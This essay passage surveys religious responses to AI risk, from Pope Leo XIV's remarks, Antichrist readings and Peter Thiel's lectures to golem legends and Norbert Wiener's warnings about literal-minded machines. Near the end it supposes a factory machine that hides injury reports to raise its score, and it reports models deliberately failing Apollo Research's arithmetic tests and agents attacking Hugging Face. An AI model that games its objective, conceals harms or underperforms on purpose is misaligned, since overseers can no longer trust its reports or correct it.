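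Pope Leo XIV renewed his warnings about AI at a Vatican meeting on 24 September, the day before he was due to speak at UNESCO in Paris, according to The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026). Four days later, when journalists asked him about AI again on the flight home from France, he said "I sleep at night" and that he was not in "panic mode", according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). But he said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that he did not think they were "fake news". McLellan (2026), in *Pope Leo says alarm over AI is not 'fake news'*, makes clear that these concerns were technology leaders' own warnings of catastrophe. Euronews' *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026) presented the remark as contradicting President Trump.

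Leo also told the journalists about a Vatican commission on AI, which began as a way to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City. Since the encyclical appeared, people from many fields have contacted the Vatican about AI. According to The Dialog, Leo said the aim is to make sure AI does not reach a point "where it could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". He was "relatively optimistic" about this, but *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* (Peterson, 2026) quotes him as adding, "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen."

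In January 2025, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* called extinction a theoretical risk, ranked it below misuse, and emphasized the danger from malicious people. Leo did not repeat that ranking in his remarks to reporters on an aeroplane, and he spoke of AI itself destroying humanity. These remarks are not Church doctrine, and he may still think misuse is the more likely route to disaster. He said he was concerned because AI specialists are worried, a reason that does not depend on the stories of Babel or the golden calf.

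## Antichrist and end-times readings, and the politics drawn from them

Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, begins from the Book of Revelation, whereas Leo XIV pointed to the worries of specialists. In *AI Has a God Problem*, a Wall Street Journal report, Higgins (2026) describes a sermon in which Hutchinson warned that "AI wants to be God" and explained how it would fit into the end times. His congregation of about 150 had been asking him about AI. He told Higgins that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had never seen so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

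The sermon is an end-times reading, which interprets present events as fulfilling biblical prophecy about the end of history. Such readings give people less power over the outcome than the idol comparison does. The Israelites chose to make the golden calf, and Moses could grind it to powder and ask God to forgive them. The enemy in the prophecies arrives at an appointed time whatever anyone decides, and only Christ can defeat him. So if AI is an idol, its makers can repent and stop, whereas if it is the beast of Revelation, believers can refuse to serve it but have little reason to think they can prevent it.

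### The beast and the man of lawlessness

Preachers rely mostly on two texts. One is Revelation 13, in which a beast rises from the sea and rules every nation for forty-two months. A second beast makes people worship the first one and its speaking image, and forces everyone to take a mark on the right hand or forehead. Nobody without the mark can buy or sell. The writer tells believers to endure, and in Revelation 19 both beasts are thrown into a lake of fire.

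The other text is the second chapter of 2 Thessalonians, a letter in Paul's name to Christians who were alarmed by a report that the day of the Lord had already come. Paul tells them to calm down, because a "man of lawlessness" has to appear first, sit in God's temple and claim to be God. Something is holding this man back for now. Paul never explains what it is, because he says his readers already know. Scholars call it the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer".

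Neither text uses the word "Antichrist", which comes from the letters of John, whose author thinks that many antichrists have already appeared. Later Christians merged these figures into one and tried to identify him, but history continued after each identification. The Lamp, a Catholic magazine, lists Attila the Hun, Muhammad, the emperor Frederick II and Napoleon among the candidates, and notes that Luther and Calvin gave the title to the papacy.

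Many American preachers today follow dispensationalism, which divides history into eras and expects a set series of events before Christ returns, usually including a world government under the Antichrist. The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) reports that when a podcast host asked N. T. Wright, an English New Testament scholar and former bishop, whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm, he replied, "It's a very American question." Wright said that British Christians have almost none of this kind of speculation. (They did export it. John Nelson Darby, who did most to develop the scheme, preached in Britain and Ireland in the nineteenth century.)

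Preachers such as those at Endtime Ministries, an American organization that matches the news to prophecy, connect the texts with AI. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI might be able to launch sophisticated attacks on governments and infrastructure within months. Endtime Ministries' *AI's Power to Destroy National Governments* presents the warning as a step on "the Road to Global Governance". Its *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI's Spiritual and Societal Risks* reports that John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity, fears AI could become a tool for surveillance and totalitarian control.

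A government that used AI to watch every payment could stop its critics from buying food, which understandably reminds people of the mark of the beast. That would be a serious danger even if Revelation had never been written. But it requires a ruler who controls the machines, so, like the speaking image, it is a poor match for an AI takeover.

The practical advice that comes with end-times readings often has nothing to do with prophecy. In CBN News' *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (2026), after a series of technical failures across American industries, Ben Peterson, a combat veteran and author, warns against depending too heavily on AI. That warning would also be useful to an atheist who runs a hospital.

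Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people hear others "projecting doom and despair", the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". An AI executive who warns of catastrophe therefore unintentionally strengthens belief in Revelation. But that belief doesn't show whether the executive is right, because a false warning would strengthen it just as much as a true one.

### Thiel's Antichrist

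Peter Thiel draws the opposite political lesson from the same prophecies. Thiel, a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) summarizes a Washington Post report, based on recordings, that he called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He took the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, writes that guards made people hand over their notebooks, pens and Bibles on the first night in Nashville.

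Thiel argues that fear of destruction by modern weapons and technologies makes people willing to accept a world government that promises to keep them safe. He expects such a government to halt technical progress, take away freedom and leave people no way out. An Antichrist who wanted to rule the world would therefore present himself as its protector. "The antichrist talks about Armageddon nonstop," Thiel says in remarks that Arc quotes, referring to the final battle in Revelation. He gives the Antichrist the slogan "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians, where Paul writes that people will be saying this just before disaster strikes.

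Thiel has developed the theory in two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, an American religious journal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that their Antichrist is a kindly administrator who talks about ethics and global coordination. They borrow him largely from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, about a gifted humanitarian whom the world adores. They count the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, among his unwitting helpers, reasoning that the treaties these two want would give a future tyrant the machinery he needs.

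In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Thiel calls Nero and possibly Napoleon "types", or forerunners, of the Antichrist. Since a ruler may still have been a forerunner even though the world did not end under him, earlier failed predictions do not count against Thiel's theory, but this also makes the theory harder to test.

The hopeful part of this reading is the restrainer, or katechon. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* quotes Thiel's description of it as a "mysterious force" that "holds back the totalitarian one-world state". He and Wolfe think technology can do some of this restraining if it moves too fast for any single power to capture. In their view, Christians faced with a choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon should refuse both and pray for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities".

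Politico obtained recordings of two of the Nashville lectures, which Tuddenham (2026) reports on in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. In the lectures, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of exploiting AI's unpopularity, and said Leo needed a popular cause to distract from the Church's child abuse scandals. Even if Thiel were right about Leo's motives, Leo could still be right about AI. Tuddenham points out that Thiel now also disagrees with the people building the technology, since Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace.

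Thiel's worry is reasonable. A body that could stop AI development everywhere would need to inspect data centres and punish governments that refused, and a bad ruler could turn those powers to other uses. People who design treaties should take this seriously, and they can do so without deciding whether anyone is the Antichrist. But Thiel's argument would be the same whether AI was about to kill everyone or was harmless. It gives no way to distinguish someone warning of a real catastrophe from someone inventing one, since both would talk about Armageddon a great deal.

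### What theologians and others replied

Douglas Farrow, a Catholic theologian, thinks the choice Thiel offers is not in the Bible. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, he says that Paul or John, if asked whether to expect the Antichrist or Armageddon, could only have answered both, because "Armageddon is Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate." Arc similarly objects that the Antichrist of biblical and medieval sources takes part in the final catastrophe, whereas Thiel's gains power by warning people about it.

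Farrow also denies that technology can either summon the Antichrist or hold him back, since that would make Christ and Antichrist "functions of science and technology". He asks why Thiel and Wolfe "show no interest in Jesus Christ", whose return is the point of the passages they use. Solovyov's story raises the same difficulty. In Lichtenberg's summary, a monk called Elder John exposes the Antichrist by asking what he personally believes about Christ, and the Antichrist cannot answer. Because the test concerns faith, neither a regulator's support for treaties nor an investor's opposition to them would determine whether that person passed.

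For centuries, Farrow explains, Christians commonly connected the restrainer with rulers who punish wrongdoing. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who allied himself with the Nazis in 1933, made the idea popular again while they were in power. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago and now argues against Thiel's use of them. Palaver's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) traces the restrainer to archaic, pre-Christian religion. In an earlier article, he argued that the philosopher René Girard, Thiel's mentor at Stanford, saw sincere Christian faith and practice as a sufficient restraint on evil. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II* argues that Paul meant something in his own time that has long since passed, and that political actors have borrowed the word for their own purposes ever since. If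 either argument is right, 2 Thessalonians does not give entrepreneurs a special role in restraining evil.

Thiel's lectures in Rome in March 2026 annoyed Italian Catholics. Fortune (2026) quotes an article in Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, that accused Thiel of not believing "humanity can be redeemed" and of wanting a very rich elite to guard everyone else against the Antichrist. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), two Catholic universities denied being involved in the event, and Paolo Benanti, who advises Pope Leo on AI, called Thiel a "political theologian".

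Thiel and Wolfe had also claimed Pope Benedict XVI as an ally. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts their evidence that Benedict thought he was living in the end times, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands him. The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because a pope could believe the end was near and still support inspections of data centres.

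Lichtenberg says that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, sells surveillance software and does best when governments don't regulate it. Lichtenberg doesn't think this makes Thiel insincere, and a person can profit from a belief that is true. His more important objection is that the theory ends discussion, because people can debate whether an audit rule is well designed, but they can't have that debate with someone who thinks the rule's supporters are preparing the way for the Antichrist.

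Smiley, who attended the Nashville lectures, thinks Thiel has made himself a leading candidate for Antichrist, since he has extreme wealth, political influence and technology that helps a state watch its citizens. Farrow similarly mentions technology magnates who promise to make "death optional". By the standards of Revelation 13, this case is at least as good as Thiel's case against others. But those standards do little to identify the Antichrist, because almost anyone with enough power and a plan to improve the world will meet some of them. Seen & Unseen, a British Christian site, notes that Britain's ruling class cast Napoleon as the Antichrist, and warns that the reaction to a supposed Antichrist can be just as destructive.

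### Whether to believe the builders

Other Christians think the danger is AI itself. Russell Moore is an American evangelical who writes for Christianity Today and formerly led the Southern Baptists' public policy office. Christianity Today (2019) reported him saying that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. On The Russell Moore Show (October 2025), he and the novelist Paul Kingsnorth discussed why AI feels more like a presence than a tool, and how religious communities might resist it. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (September 2026), Moore says that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks, "Why does no one care?"

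Moore's title makes a useful distinction between a warning and the people who give it. Disliking those people, or suspecting their motives, is no evidence that the warning is false. The executives also have a reason to keep quiet, because what they are admitting could bring them lawsuits and regulation.

British evangelicals were arguing about the same warnings that month. A researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than ten per cent, and seventy members of the British Parliament had called for an international agreement to ban superintelligence. *AI takeover*, in Evangelicals Now, collected the opinions of Christian scientists and ministers, most of whom were sceptical that AI would cause human extinction. Two of them compared AI with the Tower of Babel.

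Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that began urging caution just as their share prices looked shaky. He added that people outside the companies had been urging caution for years. This weakens his point, because those people had nothing to sell and their warning does not depend on whether executives are honest.

John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, thought fears of extinction were "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. An attack of this kind had already happened in July, when a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without authorization.

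David Watts, a biophysicist, went further and called the inevitability of superintelligence "a myth". He argued that machines could replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, and that people lived without electricity for millennia. But far fewer people were alive then, and cities today need power to pump water and keep food cold. Watts also expected rival groups of superintelligent robots to destroy one another. They might, but the fighting could also harm people nearby.

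Chris Goswami, writing for the British magazine Premier Christianity, takes the possibility of extinction much more seriously. He fears that people will build an "AI-God", and retells the old joke in which people ask a new supercomputer whether God exists and it answers, "There is now." He bases his account of the danger on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence would wipe people out if it was merely indifferent to them and they were in its way.

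Goswami wants people to keep using AI for particular jobs, such as checking cancer scans, but to refuse AGI. He asks for regulation, an international agreement and prayer. He doesn't think the race to build AGI is inevitable, because governments have already agreed on treaties to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and ban chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Thiel regards such global agreements as preparation for the Antichrist's rule.

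Goswami takes his biblical image from Babel, but a preacher of prophecy could support his policy as easily as Thiel's. Endtime Ministries and Thiel both fear a world government, but Endtime Ministries thinks AI may bring it about, while Thiel thinks the attempt to restrain AI will. A Christian who believes Revelation 13 would still need evidence about the technology to choose between the two policies.

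### What religious leaders have asked for

When Protestant leaders address governments about AI, they usually say more about human dignity and control than about prophecy. In May 2025, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter, which other Christians then signed. They tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" and ask him to set up an advisory council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, but they never mention the Antichrist (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025).

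The letter's signatories want two things that are hard to combine. They insist that America must win the AI race, writing that "There is no alternative", and say they do not want progress to slow. They also oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They can have both only if the leading company learns to control such machines before it or a rival can build one. The signatories don't explain what America should do if learning control takes longer.

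Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* noted that even the letter's position was at odds with the White House, where several advisers dismissed the idea that AI might escape human control. Perrigo also reported that the Future of Life Institute had passed the letter to journalists, which he took as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups. In October, the institute released its own *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban. The religious leaders who signed it were asking for much more than the advisory council proposed in the letter.

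In October 2025, Walter Kim, president of America's National Association of Evangelicals, joined leaders of several faiths in Rome to sign a Joint Statement on AI Ethics. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) says the statement set out five principles, beginning with accuracy and transparency. He writes that "we must shape AI before it shapes us," and he sees great opportunities in the technology.

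Later appeals dealt with particular laws and uses. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* reports that forty-three faith leaders asked Congress in November 2025 not to override state AI laws. The signatories listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) include many rabbis, a writer for a Latter-day Saint journal and an official of Liberty Counsel Action, a conservative Christian group. They would disagree about most of theology, and probably about the end times. In April 2026, Axios (2026) reported that twenty religious leaders had written to Congress about weapons. They said that a decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine", and complained that the Pentagon's policy was vague and that the defence secretary could change it at any time.

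Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, have mostly focused on AI in ordinary life. Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings*, describes a June statement by their leaders that guides pastors in using AI. *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (The Alabama Baptist, 2026) summarizes a resolution that Alabama's Baptists passed at their annual convention in November. In it, they call AI a tool under Christ's lordship, warn against deception, job losses and reliance on chatbots, and urge oversight. Yaffee (2026), in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, reports that the state's mission board wanted to remind believers that AI does not supersede faith in God. An engineer worried about losing control of a superintelligence would agree with most of this, but these statements do not address that risk.

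### Action or resignation

If God has already fixed how history ends, Christians might see no point in writing to Congress. A listener in Washington, D.C., raised a version of this problem with Wright. She feared that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and wondered whether she had misunderstood the Bible's promises or had too little faith.

Wright answered that God limits the damage sinful people can do. But he also said that God has made human beings responsible for the world, so Christians should refuse to let AI take over their decisions. He compared the present fear with the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s, and recalled that the great powers had agreed to prevent such a war. The comparison favours action, since those powers did not assume that nuclear war was impossible.

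Joseph Mattera, an American church leader, gives the fullest argument that humanity will survive. In *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026), he writes that the Bible's story ends with Christ's victory and a renewed creation, not with humanity "being exterminated by its machines". He points out that God stopped the builders of Babel and that Jesus promised to cut short the worst days so that some people would survive.

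Mattera accepts that people can cause "enormous devastation" before the end, and gives nuclear weapons as proof. The verse he cites from Matthew 24 implies that nobody would survive without God's intervention. A believer who is certain of Mattera's promise can rule out extinction, but not a disaster that kills a billion people, or an AI takeover that lasts for centuries and leaves everyone alive. Those risks are reason enough to support safety work, though the believer might give it less money than someone who thinks that everything could be lost.

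The letter to Trump is some evidence that belief in a fixed end does not always lead to resignation. One signatory, Doug Clay, headed the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal church whose official statement of beliefs includes Christ's return and thousand-year reign on earth. He still joined in asking the president for an advisory council. But people who sign open letters are unusually active, so their example is weak evidence about the members of Hutchinson's congregation. To find out how the belief affects those members, researchers would have to ask otherwise similar Christians with different views of the end what they had done about AI, and compare the answers.

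Even in the early church, believing that the end was near could lead to resignation. In the last chapter of 2 Thessalonians, Paul scolds church members who have stopped working and are living off the others, and he tells them to work quietly and earn their own food. Some scholars think they stopped because they expected Christ to return at any moment, though Paul doesn't give their reason.

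## The golem and the machine that obeys too literally

In Jewish stories, a golem is a being that people form from earth and bring to life through their knowledge of holy names. More depends on people in these stories than in end-times readings, where God decides the ending, and the golem's makers can usually unmake it. Like an idol, a golem is a lifelike thing made by people, but people bow to an idol, while the golem of the best-known legends takes orders and fetches water. Its owner can get into trouble without revering it, just by giving it an order and expecting it to understand.

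### The man who could not answer

The oldest golem story is a few lines in the Talmud's tractate Sanhedrin. In The Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi called Rava says righteous people could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no reply. "You were created by one of our colleagues," says Rabbi Zeira. "Return to your dust!" In the next lines, two other rabbis study a Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and so produce a calf, which they eat.

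Nobody in the passage objects to any of this. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, points out that the Talmud does not use the word "golem" here and never explains why Rava sent the man or why Rabbi Zeira destroyed him.

Medieval mystics wrote instructions for repeating the feat. In one set that Sapir (2023) quotes, the maker walks round reciting the letters of the alphabet, and the golem rises. If he walks backwards and recites them in reverse, it sinks into the ground and dies. These golems did no work, and Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* explains that Gershom Scholem, the twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, thought the ritual was a way to contemplate God's creative power, and that the golem had served its purpose once it existed.

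The golem entered Jewish law in 1712, according to Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans*. Certain prayers require a quorum of ten, and Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, whose ancestor Elijah of Chelm had supposedly made a golem, asked whether a golem could be the tenth. In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, he first gives a reason to say yes. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, so perhaps whatever righteous people make counts as their offspring, and therefore as one of the children of Israel.

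But Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's man. Ashkenazi doesn't think this was murder, because he reads the ban on bloodshed in Genesis 9:6 as protecting only a human who was formed inside another human. Even so, he argues that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed a man who could have helped to make up the ten, so a golem does not count toward it.

This argument infers the golem's status from how one rabbi treated it, so it would be unreliable if the rabbi had made a mistake. Gil Student, an American Orthodox rabbi, calls the reasoning "hardly rigorous" in Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025). He still finds the discussion useful because it makes people consider how to live with beings that fit no legal category, including whether it would be permissible to lie to them, steal from them or kill them.

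### The golem that warned its makers

One medieval tale connects the golem directly with false worship. Scholem discussed it at length. In *Golems and God*, Idel translates several versions and dates the earliest to between the eighth and eleventh centuries.

The story begins with God using the Book of Creation as a plan to make the world. Abraham later tries to study the same book by himself. A heavenly voice asks whether he is trying to make himself God's equal, and tells him to find a companion. Generations later, a sage called Ben Sira gets similar advice and goes to the prophet Jeremiah. They study the book together for three years, and a man comes into being.

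The man has the Hebrew words *YHWH Elohim emet*, which can mean "the LORD God is truth", on his forehead. He uses a knife in his hand to scrape away the first letter of *emet*, leaving *met*, which means "dead". Jeremiah asks why. The golem answers with a parable about a builder so skilful that the people made him their king. Then other men learned his trade, and the people deserted him for them. The golem says that God looked into the book and created the world, and all his creatures made him king. Now that Jeremiah and Ben Sira have done what God did, the golem says, people will desert God and turn to them.

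They ask what they should do. "Turn backward," the golem tells them, and he becomes dust and ashes.

A thirteenth-century version adds a story about a builder whose former pupils charge six groats for a job he does for a thaler, so his customers leave. Jeremiah concludes that people should study these things to learn the creator's power, but should not carry them out. In another version, the golem tells its two makers not to make a man again and mentions the generation of Enosh, where Maimonides begins his history of idolatry.

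The golem expects people to worship Jeremiah and Ben Sira, who made him, rather than the golem himself. It is as if the calf at Sinai had warned Aaron that people would soon bow to Aaron. The tale therefore applies more to the public's admiration for the founders of AI companies and for investors like Masayoshi Son than to the woman who prays to a chatbot.

This danger also comes from success, since a golem that fell over or could not speak would not have threatened God's reputation. The creature behaves far better than a safety researcher would hope. He notices the harm he may cause, explains it clearly, and tells his makers how to get rid of him, while Bengio and colleagues worry about systems that would do the opposite.

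Scholem thought the golem used its knife to change the inscription to "God is dead", centuries before Nietzsche used the phrase. Idel thinks the golem is the one who is dead, because the first builder in the parable loses his customers but does not die. He also suspects the warning came from outside Judaism. In an Arabic book on magic, a sorcerer makes a man who cannot speak, and a king forbids him to make another so as "not to corrupt the faith of the masses". Idel thinks the Jewish tale either borrowed from this book or shared a source with it.

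If Idel is right, the warning was a minority view. Many Jewish mystics saw making a golem as a way to imitate God or draw close to him, and Isaac of Acre, writing around 1300, praised Jeremiah and Ben Sira for giving their creature a rational soul. Idel's theory would explain why the heavenly voice in the story helps people study the book, yet the golem then forbids them to use it.

### The servant that kept growing

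Idel finds that from the late sixteenth century, the stories focus less on people mistaking the makers for God and more on the golem's size. Ashkenazi's ancestor in Chelm saw that his creature was growing larger and stronger. Triple Ampersand (2022) quotes an early account of golems that put on weight every day until they are stronger than everyone else in the house. Their frightened owners then erase the first letter of *emet*, and the golems collapse into clay.

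Jakob Grimm, the collector of fairy tales, printed a version in 1808 in which a man lets his golem grow until he can no longer reach its forehead to erase the letter and shut it off. He orders it to take off his boots, and when it bends down he erases the letter. This shuts the golem off, but it has grown so large that the clay falls on him and crushes him to death.

In the most famous golem story, Judah Loew, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Prague, makes a golem to protect the Jews from Christian violence. In a common version, he takes the holy name out of its mouth every Friday so that it can rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem runs wild until he pulls the name out. The real Loew probably had nothing to do with the legend. The Jewish Museum Berlin says that the Chelm story was just as popular until around 1900, when the Prague version displaced it.

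Yudel Rosenberg published a book of tales about Loew in 1909. Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* discusses a Brooklyn rabbi's claim that Rosenberg was the first to credit Loew with creating a golem. In one of Rosenberg's stories, Loew's wife asks the golem to fill the water barrels for Passover. It keeps pouring after they are full, because nobody has told it to stop, and floods the house.

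### Wiener's gadget worshippers

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* discusses where cybernetics bears on religion. It hardly mentions the golem until the last page, where he calls the machine the golem's "modern counterpart".

Wiener writes much more about people he calls "gadget worshipers", engineers and managers who are impatient with human beings for being slow and unpredictable. They want a subordinate that never talks back or needs a day off, and a machine seems to be one. Wiener suspects they also want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by passing it to a device that they do not fully understand but assume to be objective, though he admits this motive is hard to prove in any particular case.

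He compares this with shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and with the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blanks. The comparison is a little unfair to the sailors, who all know that the lot is arbitrary and that they chose to draw it. A machine's answer looks like a reason, so the person who follows it may not notice that they have made a choice.

Wiener's gadget worshipper wants to avoid responsibility, like Aaron, who blamed the fire for the golden calf, and the official who leaves his files unread. But "worship" is a loose word for this, because a man who keeps a machine so he can blame it later does not necessarily love it or expect it to save him.

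Wiener also says that some users of automation are guilty of sorcery, by which he means using a great power for base purposes such as private profit or nuclear war. This accusation is closer to Pope Leo's complaint about domination than to the charge of idolatry. Wiener adds that sorcerers are themselves in danger, because magic gives people literally what they asked for.

### A wish to the letter

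His main example is "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they ask for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that machinery has killed him and that the company is offering them £200. They wish their son back, and something knocks at the door in the night. They use the third wish to send it away. The paw grants what they ask for, but they had not said that they didn't want the money if it meant their son's death.

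Wiener (1960) had already given an industrial example in the *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener gives no figures, but suppose each bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 15, and customers will buy 6,000 a day. The machine is scored on the number of bottles it makes, but the owner wants profit, which is 15 cents for every bottle sold minus 10 cents for every bottle made.

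| Bottles made per day | Machine's score | Owner's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $150 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | $300 |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | $0 |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | −$300 |

Up to 6,000 bottles, the score and the profit rise together. If the factory's old equipment can't make more than that, the machine appears to do exactly what the owner wants, and no test would show him otherwise. When he installs equipment that can make 12,000, the machine runs it at full speed because that gives the highest score. After 180 days, he has lost $54,000 and has more than a million unsold bottles.

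He could change the score to profit. The machine might then save money by making the glass so thin that the bottles cut people's hands. He could add a penalty for injuries, but the machine might score higher by hiding injury reports than by thickening the glass. Each correction covers only a harm he has thought of, and a more capable machine will find more ways to raise its score that he didn't foresee.

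This is the difficulty of specifying goals, which is now a large part of alignment. Wiener wrote that people had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In the book he adds that human weakness used to protect people from much of their own folly, as slow equipment had protected the owner.

People usually manage with badly stated wishes because they can see how things are going and change their minds. Wiener especially worried that a machine might work so fast that it finished the job before anyone understood what it was doing, like a car that has hit the wall by the time the driver reacts. He would not have ridden in a self-steering car on its first trial without a handle for taking over. He thought failsafe devices were worth having, but only against dangers that somebody had already recognized.

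Wiener also thought that machines could do more than what people had put into them. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, a draughts program of the time could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener compared the owner of such a machine to a Roman with a clever Greek slave. The Roman wants the slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

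### Imitating God or replacing him

Alan Turing answered a religious objection to thinking machines in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The objection was that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives to human beings and not to machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power. If God saw fit to give a soul to an elephant, he could do so, and he could do the same for a machine. The people who built it would no more be usurping God's power than parents do when they have children. Both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

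Turing said he was not much impressed by theological arguments, whatever they were meant to support, so he was probably being playful. But his comparison with parents resembles one that Ashkenazi had seriously considered for the golem. It is a good reply to the claim that a thinking machine must be an insult to God. It doesn't show that God would ever give a machine a soul, and it gives little reassurance about safety, since parents cannot control how their children turn out.

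Judah Loew, whom legend credits with making the Prague golem, would have disagreed with Turing. In a passage that Idel translates, Loew says that the man Rava made could not speak because nobody can make something equal to himself. He adds that even God cannot create another God.

Recent Jewish writers disagree about whether AI raises this problem. The Dayton Jewish Observer's *The tipping point* calls the technological revolution "a religious task". *What, if not golems?*, from the same publication, is more careful. It quotes the political scientist Charles Rubin's warning that human beings cannot make something out of nothing as God did. It also quotes Rabbi Byron Sherwin, who thought that the wisdom of the golem's makers lay in "knowing when to stop", as God did on the seventh day. Sherwin's advice is sound, but AI developers, unlike God, have competitors who may keep working if they stop.

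Hollander's *Rabbi Lamm, Aliens, and Imitating God in the Age of AI* revisits a 1965 essay in which Rabbi Norman Lamm asked what use God would be if humans could reproduce the processes that create life. The golem's parable about the builder who lost his customers raises much the same question.

In *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age*, Student (2026) treats AI as a tool and bases all his other conclusions on that. A year earlier, he had suggested that an AI might be subject to the moral laws that reason can discover, such as the bans on murder and theft. The two views are hard to combine, because people don't usually think of tools as having moral duties.

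ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic had privately gathered religious figures from around the world to discuss how to treat its AI. Mois Navon, a rabbi and former senior figure at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, told Anthropic's founders that if they believed Claude was human, they were employing slaves. Navon used the comparison with slavery to ask whether the owners of intelligent machines would be doing wrong, whereas Wiener had used it to explain why such machines would be hard to control. Navon does not share the most frightening predictions about AI agents.

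*El golem no contestaba* (Perfil, 2026), by the Argentine technology writer Joan Cwaik, discusses Pope Leo's warning that giving rights to AI systems could hide human responsibility. Cwaik draws the same lesson from the mute man in the Talmud and the golem of Prague, that someone has to answer for what the machine does. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports a different worry among strictly Orthodox rabbis, who see the technology as a threat to the whole social fabric.

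Rabbi Max Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, complains that Jewish classes and sermons on AI mostly ask philosophical questions, such as what it means to be human, when Jews should be working out how to protect humanity and campaigning for it. This is a fair criticism of the debate about prayer quorums, but it applies less to the story of the man who could not reach his golem's forehead, which is about a more practical problem.

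### Training instead of inscription

Evolve's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem* points out that the Prague golem could think, plan and act but could not speak, whereas chatbots are known for speaking. Rabbi Zeira's test would no longer expose an artificial man. The contrast has weakened since AI models began to work as agents, which act as well as talk. Jeremiah's golem, which could speak, now resembles them more than the Prague golem does.

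A more serious difference is that a golem's maker writes the word that gives it life and can read that word. Developers also write instructions for a model in ordinary language, and a company can attach them to every conversation, like the scroll in the golem's mouth. But whether the model follows them depends on its training, and nobody can read the result of training the way the maker can read the word on the golem's forehead.

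Unlike the golem and the monkey's paw, a model can go wrong without taking an order too literally. Rosenberg's golem floods the house because someone asked for water. The designers of the agent in the coin game asked for the right thing, but the agent learned something else. The models that failed Apollo Research's arithmetic tests on purpose were not taking an order too literally either.

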